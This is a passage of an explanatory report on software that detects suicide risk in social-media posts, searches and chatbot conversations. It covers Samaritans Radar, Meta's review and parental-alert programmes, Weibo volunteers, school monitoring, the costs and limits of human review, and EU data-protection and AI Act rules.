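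Many people with mental health problems objected strongly to Radar. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) explains that they often used Twitter to talk to one another, and that someone with few followers could reasonably expect a tweet in the middle of the night to go almost unnoticed. Radar emailed such tweets to people who might include a stalker or a bully. Some users felt they would have to censor themselves and so lose the support they had found there. Samaritans had a list of accounts that Radar would ignore, but it was meant for organisations. After the complaints, the charity opened it to individuals, who had to write in to be added.

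Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It closed the service for good in March 2015 and deleted the data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had meanwhile examined whether Radar was legal. The blog post Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces its letter to the charity. The regulator concluded that Radar risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the Data Protection Act, for several reasons:

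- The charity had decided how and why Radar used people's data, so it was legally responsible for them, which it denied.
- Radar stored the flagged tweets and counted the flags against each account. Many of the tweets probably contained information about health, which the law protects more strictly.
- A public tweet is still personal data. People would not expect their words to trigger an email from a suicide-prevention charity, and such an email carries more weight than the tweet alone.
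- Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, which made it doubtful that the processing was fair.

The charity had tested Radar on many people during a year of development, but most had some connection to the project and many wanted it to succeed. The charity had not carried out a full privacy assessment.

The 4% is a press figure of unknown origin, but it is about what one would expect from the base-rate calculation. The regulator knew of no complaints showing that Radar had caused anyone actual damage. Neither its letter nor the charity's account mentions anyone whom an alert had helped.

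### Facebook's detection programme

In 2017 Facebook began using machine learning to find posts by people who might be at risk, and it sent the flagged posts to its own staff instead of to the writer's contacts. In November of that year it began extending the programme beyond the United States. Rosen (2017), in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, announced that the software would also cover live video and put the most worrying reports at the front of the reviewers' queue.

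Facebook's software used one classifier to score the text of a post and another to score the comments under it, based on how closely they resembled confirmed cases (Card, 2018, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention*). A random forest then combined these scores with other details, such as the time and day. The time and day were included because experts had told the company that people often think about suicide in the early morning and on Sundays.

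The comments helped to separate urgent cases from the rest. Under the most serious posts, friends tended to ask where the writer was or whether anyone had heard from them, while under less urgent ones they wrote that the person could call at any time. A post-level hybrid network never receives this kind of context. However, when software relies on comments, it has less evidence about people whose posts nobody answers.

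Early versions of the system raised so many false alarms that the reviewers could not use them. The engineers had few true cases and an enormous number of ordinary posts, and words such as "die" and "goodbye" appeared in both. They solved the problem by replacing the ordinary posts with a different set of negative examples: posts that worried users had reported but trained reviewers had judged harmless, including exaggerated complaints about homework. A network trained on SuicideWatch and r/teenagers has no such examples, because nobody checked whether the posts from either forum were alarming or harmless.

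A reviewer at Facebook read each flagged post. If the writer seemed to be at risk, Facebook showed them helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, it could ask local authorities to carry out a wellness check, a visit to see whether the person is safe.

The company has published several counts of the results:

| Period | What the company counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
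| One month in late 2017 | Wellness checks prompted by the software | over 100 |
| From 2017 to September 2018 | Wellness checks prompted by the software | over 1,000 |
| About a year, to late 2018 | People whom first responders reached with Facebook's help | around 3,500 |
| The year before July 2026's announcement | Referrals to emergency services from Facebook and Instagram | over 19,000 |

The four numbers do not show a trend, because the first two count only cases the software found, while the others may include posts that users reported.

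Some evidence suggests that the software affected who got attention. Rosen reports that the urgent reports it picked out reached local authorities twice as fast as others, and that it found some videos that might have gone unreported. Mosseri (2020), in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe*, reports that it had detected more than 80% of the accounts that Instagram's parent company referred to local organisations and emergency services in the United States between August and October 2020. Friends might have reported some of these people later, but probably not all.

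What happened after the referrals is much less clear. The announcements do not give figures for how many people responders found in danger, or how many were safe and had an unexpected visit from the police. Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research firm, summarised an investigation by *The New York Times* that examined four police reports and suggested that the programme did not always work as intended. Four reports are too few to show how often it went wrong.

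### Why the European Union was left out

Facebook did not launch the programme in the European Union, whose General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. The company insisted that its software did not make diagnoses. Tara Hopkins, Instagram's head of policy for Europe, acknowledged in GDPR.report (2020) that there were doubts about whether the law allowed the software, because it might amount to a judgement about someone's mental health, but she argued that the public interest justified using it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company's main regulator in the EU, had "strongly cautioned" Facebook about the safeguards in its first proposal.

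In November 2020 the company introduced part of the system in the EU and the UK. The software could make suspected posts harder to find, and automatically remove a post if it was very confident that the post broke the rules. It could not send posts to human reviewers, so nobody could use a flag to offer help. Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* reports Hopkins's explanation that regulators might consider a reviewer's decision about whether to send someone extra support a mental health assessment.

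The rules therefore allowed a program to hide a distressed person's post but not to show it to someone who could help. They also protected privacy by keeping staff from judging the mental health of people who had never agreed to it.

The change came first in the UK. In April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator, the company began sending posts that the software found there to reviewers, who could connect the writers with Samaritans or call the emergency services. Mosseri's update from that month still lists the EU as the exception. Researchers could usefully compare emergency referrals, hospital admissions for self-harm and unnecessary police visits in Britain before and after the change with those in similar EU countries, although many other things also changed over those years.

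### Volunteers on Weibo

On Weibo, a Chinese network similar to X, strangers do the work that Facebook gives to its staff. After a user known as Zoufan died by suicide, people began to confide their own despair in the comments under Zoufan's last post. *Exploring the Suicide Mechanism Path of High-Suicide-Risk Adolescents* puts the number of comments at more than a million. Chinese users call such a page a "tree hole", a place to tell secrets. According to *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology*, stigma keeps many people in China from telling family, friends or professionals about suicidal thoughts, and Weibo has become the main channel for expressing them.

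Huang Zhisheng, an AI researcher in Amsterdam, built a program that scans the comments and rates the risk in each. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the links between them. According to Global Times, volunteers receive its reports three times a day and form a small group to help each person at high risk. People at risk are far more common on such a page than on Weibo as a whole, so a far larger share of the flags should be correct.

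BBC News' *The Chinese suicides prevented by AI from afar* describes the project's first rescue, in April 2018. A 22-year-old student had written that she planned to end her life two days later. Volunteers searched her earlier posts, found a friend's phone number and passed the information to her college. She had not consented to any of this, but asking first might have taken too long. South China Morning Post reported a gentler case, in which a stranger messaged a man living alone to ask whether he was all right and would like to talk. He was moved, and the two became friends.

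Published counts of the people helped vary widely. Volunteers told the BBC that they had rescued nearly 700 people in 18 months, and Huang later told the South China Morning Post that the number was more than 1,000. The review *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness* credits the project with preventing 3,629 "potential suicides".

These figures come from the people who run the project, and there is no comparison group. The number of people helped is also very different from the number of deaths prevented. About 2% of people die by suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, according to the figures Spittal and colleagues use. If the 3,629 people had faced that risk, about 73 would have died within a year without help. The true number could be much higher, since some had set a date, or lower, since others were probably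 never going to act. A message that comforts someone who is isolated is a benefit even if it prevents no death.

A separate project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences handles consent more clearly. Since November 2016 its researchers have run a model on the comments under Zoufan's post, and people check what it flags. *Exploring the Suicide Mechanism Path of High-Suicide-Risk Adolescents* describes an online counselling service whose participants gave informed consent when they joined, with an ethics board's approval. The researchers had interview records for 3,627 users. This consent covered the counselling and the research, but the model had to scan people's comments before anyone could ask for their consent.

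### Software in schools

Schools use monitoring software that scans pupils' writing and alerts staff to possible signs of suicide or self-harm. Pupils have less choice about being monitored than people who post on social media, since they need their school accounts for lessons. They also write a lot that isn't about themselves.

Suppose 1,000 pupils each write 20 texts a week, one text in 1,000 expresses suicidal thoughts, and the software performs like Bhuiyan and colleagues' network. Each week it would flag about 19 of the 20 texts that express suicidal thoughts, but also about 1,080 harmless ones, or more than one per pupil. Essays about a tragedy, short stories and song lyrics would probably be among them. To reduce false alarms, a school would have to set a much stricter cut-off, and it would then miss more of the pupils it wanted to find.

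False alarms also have different consequences in a school, because the staff who receive the flag know the pupil, may talk to the parents and will go on teaching the pupil. A wrong flag could start a helpful conversation, but it could also teach pupils to keep their feelings out of anything they write. Measuring the benefit would require following up the flagged pupils and a comparable group in schools without the software, not just counting alerts.

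### What Meta runs in 2026

Meta, formerly Facebook, still scans posts and live videos on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Suicide prevention* describes almost the same process as in 2017. The company uses the technology to get help to people in "many countries" but does not name them.

The main change in 2026 is that Meta now also alerts parents. In February it announced alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account, sent when the teenager repeatedly searches for terms linked to suicide or self-harm within a short time (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for terms*). Instagram blocks these searches and shows helplines instead. In October Meta extended the alerts to Facebook searches (Broderick, 2026, *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens' suicide, self-harm searches*). Requiring several searches works like a stricter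 cut-off. It avoids alerts about teenagers who searched once for homework, but it also misses those who searched once because they were considering suicide or self-harm.

In July Meta (2026) added parental alerts about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. A dedicated program looks for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and a person reviews every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. The service began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer it worldwide by the end of the year.

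Larry Magid, who heads the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, supports the alerts. He thinks that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be in danger. If caring parents have noticed nothing, an alert could bring a teenager help that a chatbot cannot give. But a parent may also be the reason for the distress, and a teenager who expects a report may stop confiding in anyone, as Twitter users feared they would have to under Radar. Searches and chats are more private than posts, because people do not write them for an audience.

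Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is about to end their life. The chatbot's replies have had more outside scrutiny than the alerts to parents. More than 75 clinicians reviewed its answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and Meta says it is using their comments to make the chatbot acknowledge teenagers' feelings and avoid ending conversations abruptly. Meta's announcement gives no figures for how many alerts were justified or how the teenagers fared afterward.

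## Why is human review argued to remain necessary, and what can it do?

At Facebook, staff read each flagged post before the company offered help or called the emergency services. There are several separate arguments for having a person review a post and its context before anyone acts, and better models would weaken only some of them.

### What a person can find out

A reviewer who receives the invented post "That's it, I'm out. Thanks for everything" can open the thread, see that the writer was leaving a card game and close the flag. A network that scores single posts can't do this, but an LLM could be given the thread too. If models came to interpret irony and conversations as well as clinicians do, this argument for human review would be much weaker.

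Human reviewers are harder to replace when they can question the writer directly. The answers can reveal facts missing from earlier posts, such as whether the writer is alone tonight. Software can ask questions too, but a person can also stay in touch and arrange help.

Neither a human reviewer nor a model can count on an honest answer about suicidal thoughts. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Busch and colleagues in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their final conversations. The figure covers only people who died, so it does not show how many people who deny suicidal thoughts are in danger. Still, a person's denial is a poor reason to close a flag on a post that suggests otherwise.

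### What a wrong flag costs

A wrong flag can bring the police to someone's door or reveal their state of mind to relatives. How far better models would solve this depends on the base rate. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a case, the program finds 94% of cases, and 90% of its flags should be correct. The share of harmless posts that it may flag is then

1 − s = 0.94 × 0.001 × (1 / 0.9 − 1) / 0.999 = 0.0001

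That target allows a model to flag about one harmless post in 9,600, whereas Bhuiyan and colleagues' network flags about one in 19. A model that understood every joke would come closer to the target, but it would probably still flag some posts by ill or bereaved people whom even a clinician could not classify from the text.

Some harm does not depend on accuracy at all. A Samaritans Radar alert could be right about the writer and still reach a stalker.

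Human review also reduces the writer's privacy, because a stranger reads the post. At the same base rate, reviewers of the hybrid network's flags would read 53,800 harmless posts in every million, many of them about illness or grief. Any defense of review as a protection for writers has to account for this loss of privacy.

### Who answers for the decision

If the police force open a door because of a false alarm, the person inside is entitled to an explanation from someone who can admit the mistake. This argument would hold even if models became much more accurate, because a program cannot apologise or pay compensation.

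Assigning responsibility does not require a person to read every flag. The British regulator held Samaritans responsible for Radar's data, although Radar's alerts were automatic. Responsibility can rest with the organisation that chose the program and its cut-off. Giving a reviewer one minute per flag may make responsibility harder to assign, because the company can blame the reviewer for errors that its own targets made likely.

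### What kind of help

Nobody can tell from a score of 0.77 whether the writer needs a friend, a doctor, a safe place to sleep or nothing. Better models would only partly weaken this argument for human review, because an LLM can pick out problems the writer mentions, such as debt or a bereavement, but not what the writer leaves out.

A company's reviewer, like a model, often cannot talk with the person who wrote the post. The argument for human review therefore supports a conversation with someone trained to assess needs more than a second reading of the post. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Online Safety, AI and Suicide Prevention at WHA79* (2026), an account of an event during the World Health Assembly, takes a similar view of referrals from social media and AI tools. The shared priorities it lists include a "clear and adequately resourced handoff to a trained person",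 in place of a disclaimer or a list of hotlines.

### How well people judge risk from posts

Human review is only as good as the reviewers. The detailed counts in Shing and colleagues' study of SuicideWatch users allow a rough estimate of how specialists and paid lay workers would do as reviewers. The table counts a person as at risk if the comparison group rated the risk as moderate or severe:

| Readers | Compared with | At-risk people recognised | Other people cleared |
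|---|---|---|---|
| Lay workers with detailed instructions | All four specialists | 140 of 159 (88%) | 54 of 86 (63%) |
| Two specialists relying on their training | Two specialists with detailed instructions | 148 of 149 (99%) | 58 of 96 (60%) |

The lay workers missed about one at-risk person in eight. If a program found 94% of cases and reviewers like these then checked its flags, together they would find about 83%. The specialists missed almost nobody, but they and the lay workers both rated as at risk about four in ten of the people whom the comparison group rated as not at risk.

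Reviewers on a social network would probably clear a larger share of false alarms than this sample suggests, because everyone in it had posted in a crisis forum, where few flags would come from posts about card games or homework. But each lay rating combined the answers of at least three workers, and a reviewer working alone would be less reliable.

Detailed instructions may help specialists agree. The two specialists who had them reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the two who didn't. Shing and colleagues credit the instructions, but with only two people in each pair, the difference could come from the individuals. One of the specialists without the instructions agreed with each of the two who had them at 0.82 or 0.83, almost as well as those two agreed with each other.

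The instructions also told readers never to lower a rating because a later post was more hopeful. This suits a dataset that records the worst point in someone's posts, but a reviewer deciding whether to call for help also needs to know how the writer is now.

Human reviewers are better suited to judging what a person is expressing, and whether someone should contact them, than to predicting what that person will do. Earlier research predicted such outcomes little better than chance, and high agreement among readers does not show that their predictions were right.

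### When reviewers follow the machine

Shing and colleagues' readers judged the posts without seeing a program's verdict. So did the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study of suicide memes, who agreed only moderately on irony. Someone reviewing flagged posts already knows that a program has found something and may go along with it, a tendency called automation bias. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how well people review flagged posts.

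If a program wrongly flagged 53,800 of a million posts and human reviewers cleared 63% of those flags, about 20,000 would remain. If the reviewers accepted the program's verdict on half the flags without thinking and cleared 63% of the rest, about 36,900 would remain.

The opposite habit, dismissing flags without reading them, is just as dangerous. At the same base rate, 98 of every 100 flags are false, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right 98% of the time but help none of the people at risk. An organisation could detect both habits by mixing posts with known answers into the queue, some harmless and some not. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement.

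Word-level explanations, such as SHAP values, might make over-reliance worse. Bhuiyan and colleagues show a chart for one post, which their network scored at 0.59, and the word that raised the score most is in red. A reviewer who sees "last" in red may read the post as a farewell, the kind of misreading Bhuiyan and colleagues warn about. They want mental health professionals to test whether the explanations match clinical reasoning and help with decisions to intervene.

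Until someone runs that test, a reviewer would gain more from seeing the evidence. Shing and colleagues asked their readers to mark the post that best supported each rating. A program could do the same and link to the surrounding thread, so that the reviewer could disagree with its interpretation, which is hard to do from a coloured word alone.

### Hours, delay and distress

The number of flags determines how many reviewers an organisation needs. The table applies the three cut-offs estimated earlier to a million posts with 1,000 cases. One minute is enough to read a post, and five minutes might be enough to read the thread and some of the writer's history as well:

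| Share of cases flagged | Flags | Hours at one minute each | Hours at five minutes each | Reviewing time per case found, at five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 54,740 | 912 | 4,562 | 4.9 hours |
| 80% | 10,900 | 182 | 908 | 1.1 hours |
| 50% | 1,280 | 21 | 107 | 13 minutes |

If an hour of review cost $30 (an invented figure), each case found would cost about $146 at the loosest cut-off and $6 at the strictest. But at the strictest cut-off, nobody would read the posts of another 440 people.

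Delays grow quickly once reviewers fall behind. If the million posts arrived evenly over one day, the loosest cut-off would produce 38 flags a minute, enough to keep 190 reviewers reading at all times. With 150 reviewers, the backlog would grow by eight flags a minute. After eight hours, a new flag would wait more than two hours for review.

Reviewing the most urgent flags first, as Facebook did, shortens the wait for people whose posts look alarming. But it also leaves part of the decision to the program. A farewell phrased as a joke would get a low score and be reviewed last.

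The work is also hard on reviewers. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that posts about suicide can distress some of the people who see them, and reviewers see them all day. Better filtering adds to the strain because more of the flagged posts are genuine. A reviewer who reads 72 flags in a six-hour day would see about one genuine case at the loosest cut-off and 28 at the strictest. An organisation with a stricter cut-off may therefore need fewer reviewers but should give each of them shorter shifts and more support.

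### Three ways to divide the work

An organisation can have people review every flag, or only the posts that the program classifies with low confidence. It can also have the program offer help directly to the writer and keep human review for decisions about contacting anyone else.

Song and colleagues' two-stage system gives an idea of the second design, although it passes posts to LLMs and not to people. In their test it passed on 52% of the suicidal posts and 13% of the others. The table applies those shares to the same million posts. For the first and third designs it uses the hybrid network's estimated cut-offs, with offers of help at the loosest one and human review at the strictest:

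| Design | Posts that people read | Hours at five minutes each | Cases that people read, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every flag | 54,740 | 4,562 | 940 |
| Review of doubtful posts only | 132,700 | 11,060 | 516 |
| Automatic offers, review before contacting others | 1,280 | 107 | 500 |

Reviewing only doubtful posts takes the most work, because the system also sends reviewers every long post. A narrower definition of doubt would help, but a program trained on a collection in which half the posts are cases would still give scores that are far too high where cases are rarer. Suppose 95% of the posts it scores at 0.95 in its own collection are cases. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of posts with that score would be cases. For 95% of flagged posts to be cases there, the score would have to be at least 0.99995.

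Because cases are rare on a general social network, almost every flag there is doubtful, even those to which the program gives high confidence. Having people review doubtful posts works much better on a crisis forum, where cases are common.

The third design looks best for a general platform. In this example, 940 of the 1,000 writers would get an offer of help at once, and 107 hours of review would cover the 1,280 posts that might lead to contact with someone else. Its weakness is that 440 people would get only an offer. Many might ignore it, and IASP's objection to lists of hotlines applies here. A button that lets writers ask for a person to contact them would add a route to review that does not depend on the score and that they have consented to.

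Automatic offers also shift work to helplines. Margaret Meagher of Crisis Text Line, a text-message support service, told the Geneva event that platforms and AI tools already send people in distress to services like hers, according to IASP. These referrals often come without coordination, clinical standards or funding for the service that receives them. If one in 100 of the 54,740 offers led to a conversation, helplines would have to staff nearly 550 more conversations for every million posts.

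### When minutes matter

The case for acting without review is that a review queue can delay help for writers the program has correctly identified, some of whom may not have two hours to wait. In many places and languages, no trained reviewer is on duty at night, or at all. A tip sheet for researchers from UMass Chan Medical School (2026) includes a question about the ethics of offering AI tools when the alternative is no support.

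Whether this justifies an automatic call to the police depends on what reviewers would have caught and what they would have missed. Take 1,000 flags from a strict cut-off and suppose that 40 of the writers are in immediate danger. Suppose also that reviewers send the police only to people whose risk they rate as severe, and that they are as accurate as Shing and colleagues' readers:

| Who decides | People in danger reached | Unneeded police visits |
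|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40 of 40 | 960 |
| Lay readers | 31 of 40 | 296 |
| Specialists relying on their training | 31 of 40 | 98 |

Review by specialists would prevent about 860 unneeded visits but miss nine people in danger, or about 96 visits prevented for each person missed. Someone who would accept 100 frightening visits to strangers to reach one more person in danger should therefore prefer no review. That preference is not absurd, and defenders of human review rarely address it directly.

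The calculation leaves out the fact that emergency crews making 960 unneeded visits are not available for other calls. It also leaves out the chance that people who hear about such visits will stop writing about despair, as some Twitter users said they would under Radar, leaving the program with nothing to find. The nine would not necessarily go without help either. In Shing and colleagues' data, when the specialists relying on their training underrated someone in this group, they always chose moderate risk, which could prompt a direct message or a phone call.

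Speed is therefore a good reason to send the writer an offer of help at once, while a reviewer reads the post. It is a much weaker reason to send the police without review, unless the program's flags become far more reliable than those of any system whose figures are public.

### What EU law requires

European law makes a similar division. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

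A police visit almost certainly affects a person significantly enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, while a message with a helpline number probably does not. The article has no separate exception for saving a life, so a platform that wanted its software to call the police unaided would need a law that allowed it or the user's prior consent. If a person makes the decision, the article no longer applies, but a reviewer who approves every flag without reading it is not really making the decision.

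The European Commission has proposed loosening the current rule, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reports that a compromise draft among the member states dropped the change. Negotiations on the wider package were still under way in late May 2026, when the Council of the EU set out another revised text in *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

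The EU's AI Act has an article on human oversight that applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Under the version in force since July 2026, published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to check every output. It requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

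These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable in July. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition mostly do not cover software that looks for despair, because they apply to systems that infer emotions or intentions from *biometric* data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a moderation tool that scans text and pictures as outside the related category of biometric categorisation, because it does not rely on biometric data. By the same reasoning, the emotion recognition rules would not cover a hybrid network that reads posts, though they would cover a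 program that judged sadness from the voice in a live video.

The Act has also banned emotion recognition in schools and workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban, too, as limited to biometric data, so it does not cover software that scans pupils' essays.

A detector could still count as high-risk because of how its flags are used. Annex III lists systems that set priorities for emergency services. The European Commission's examples include a chatbot that sorts messages to emergency mental health services by urgency, and a tool that marks waiting emergency calls as life-threatening. The call tool is included even though a human call-taker makes the decision. Adding a reviewer therefore does not take a system out of the high-risk class, as the legal commentary site datenrecht.ch also points out.

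None of these examples describes a platform that ranks its users' posts and then decides whom to report, and a post is not a call to an emergency service. Software that only offers help to the writer seems less likely to be classified as high-risk than software that ranks people for a police visit. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, according to their general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether such software is high-risk.

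### What IASP asks for

IASP has no legal power, but its members include the researchers and clinicians whose services receive many of the referrals. In 2026 its AI taskforce was working on policy briefs, position statements and guidance for governments, practitioners and technology companies, according to IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*. Besides handoff to a trained person, the priorities from the Geneva event include regulating whole systems, not just individual posts, more money for the human services to which AI directs people, and involving young people in designing the tools.

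By these priorities, a company that employs careful reviewers has met only part of its obligation. Saisha M of the Mariwala Health Initiative, an Indian mental health organisation, pointed out at the same event that a referral does little good where there is no working, properly funded health service. Reviewers there may recognise that someone is in danger but have nowhere to send them.
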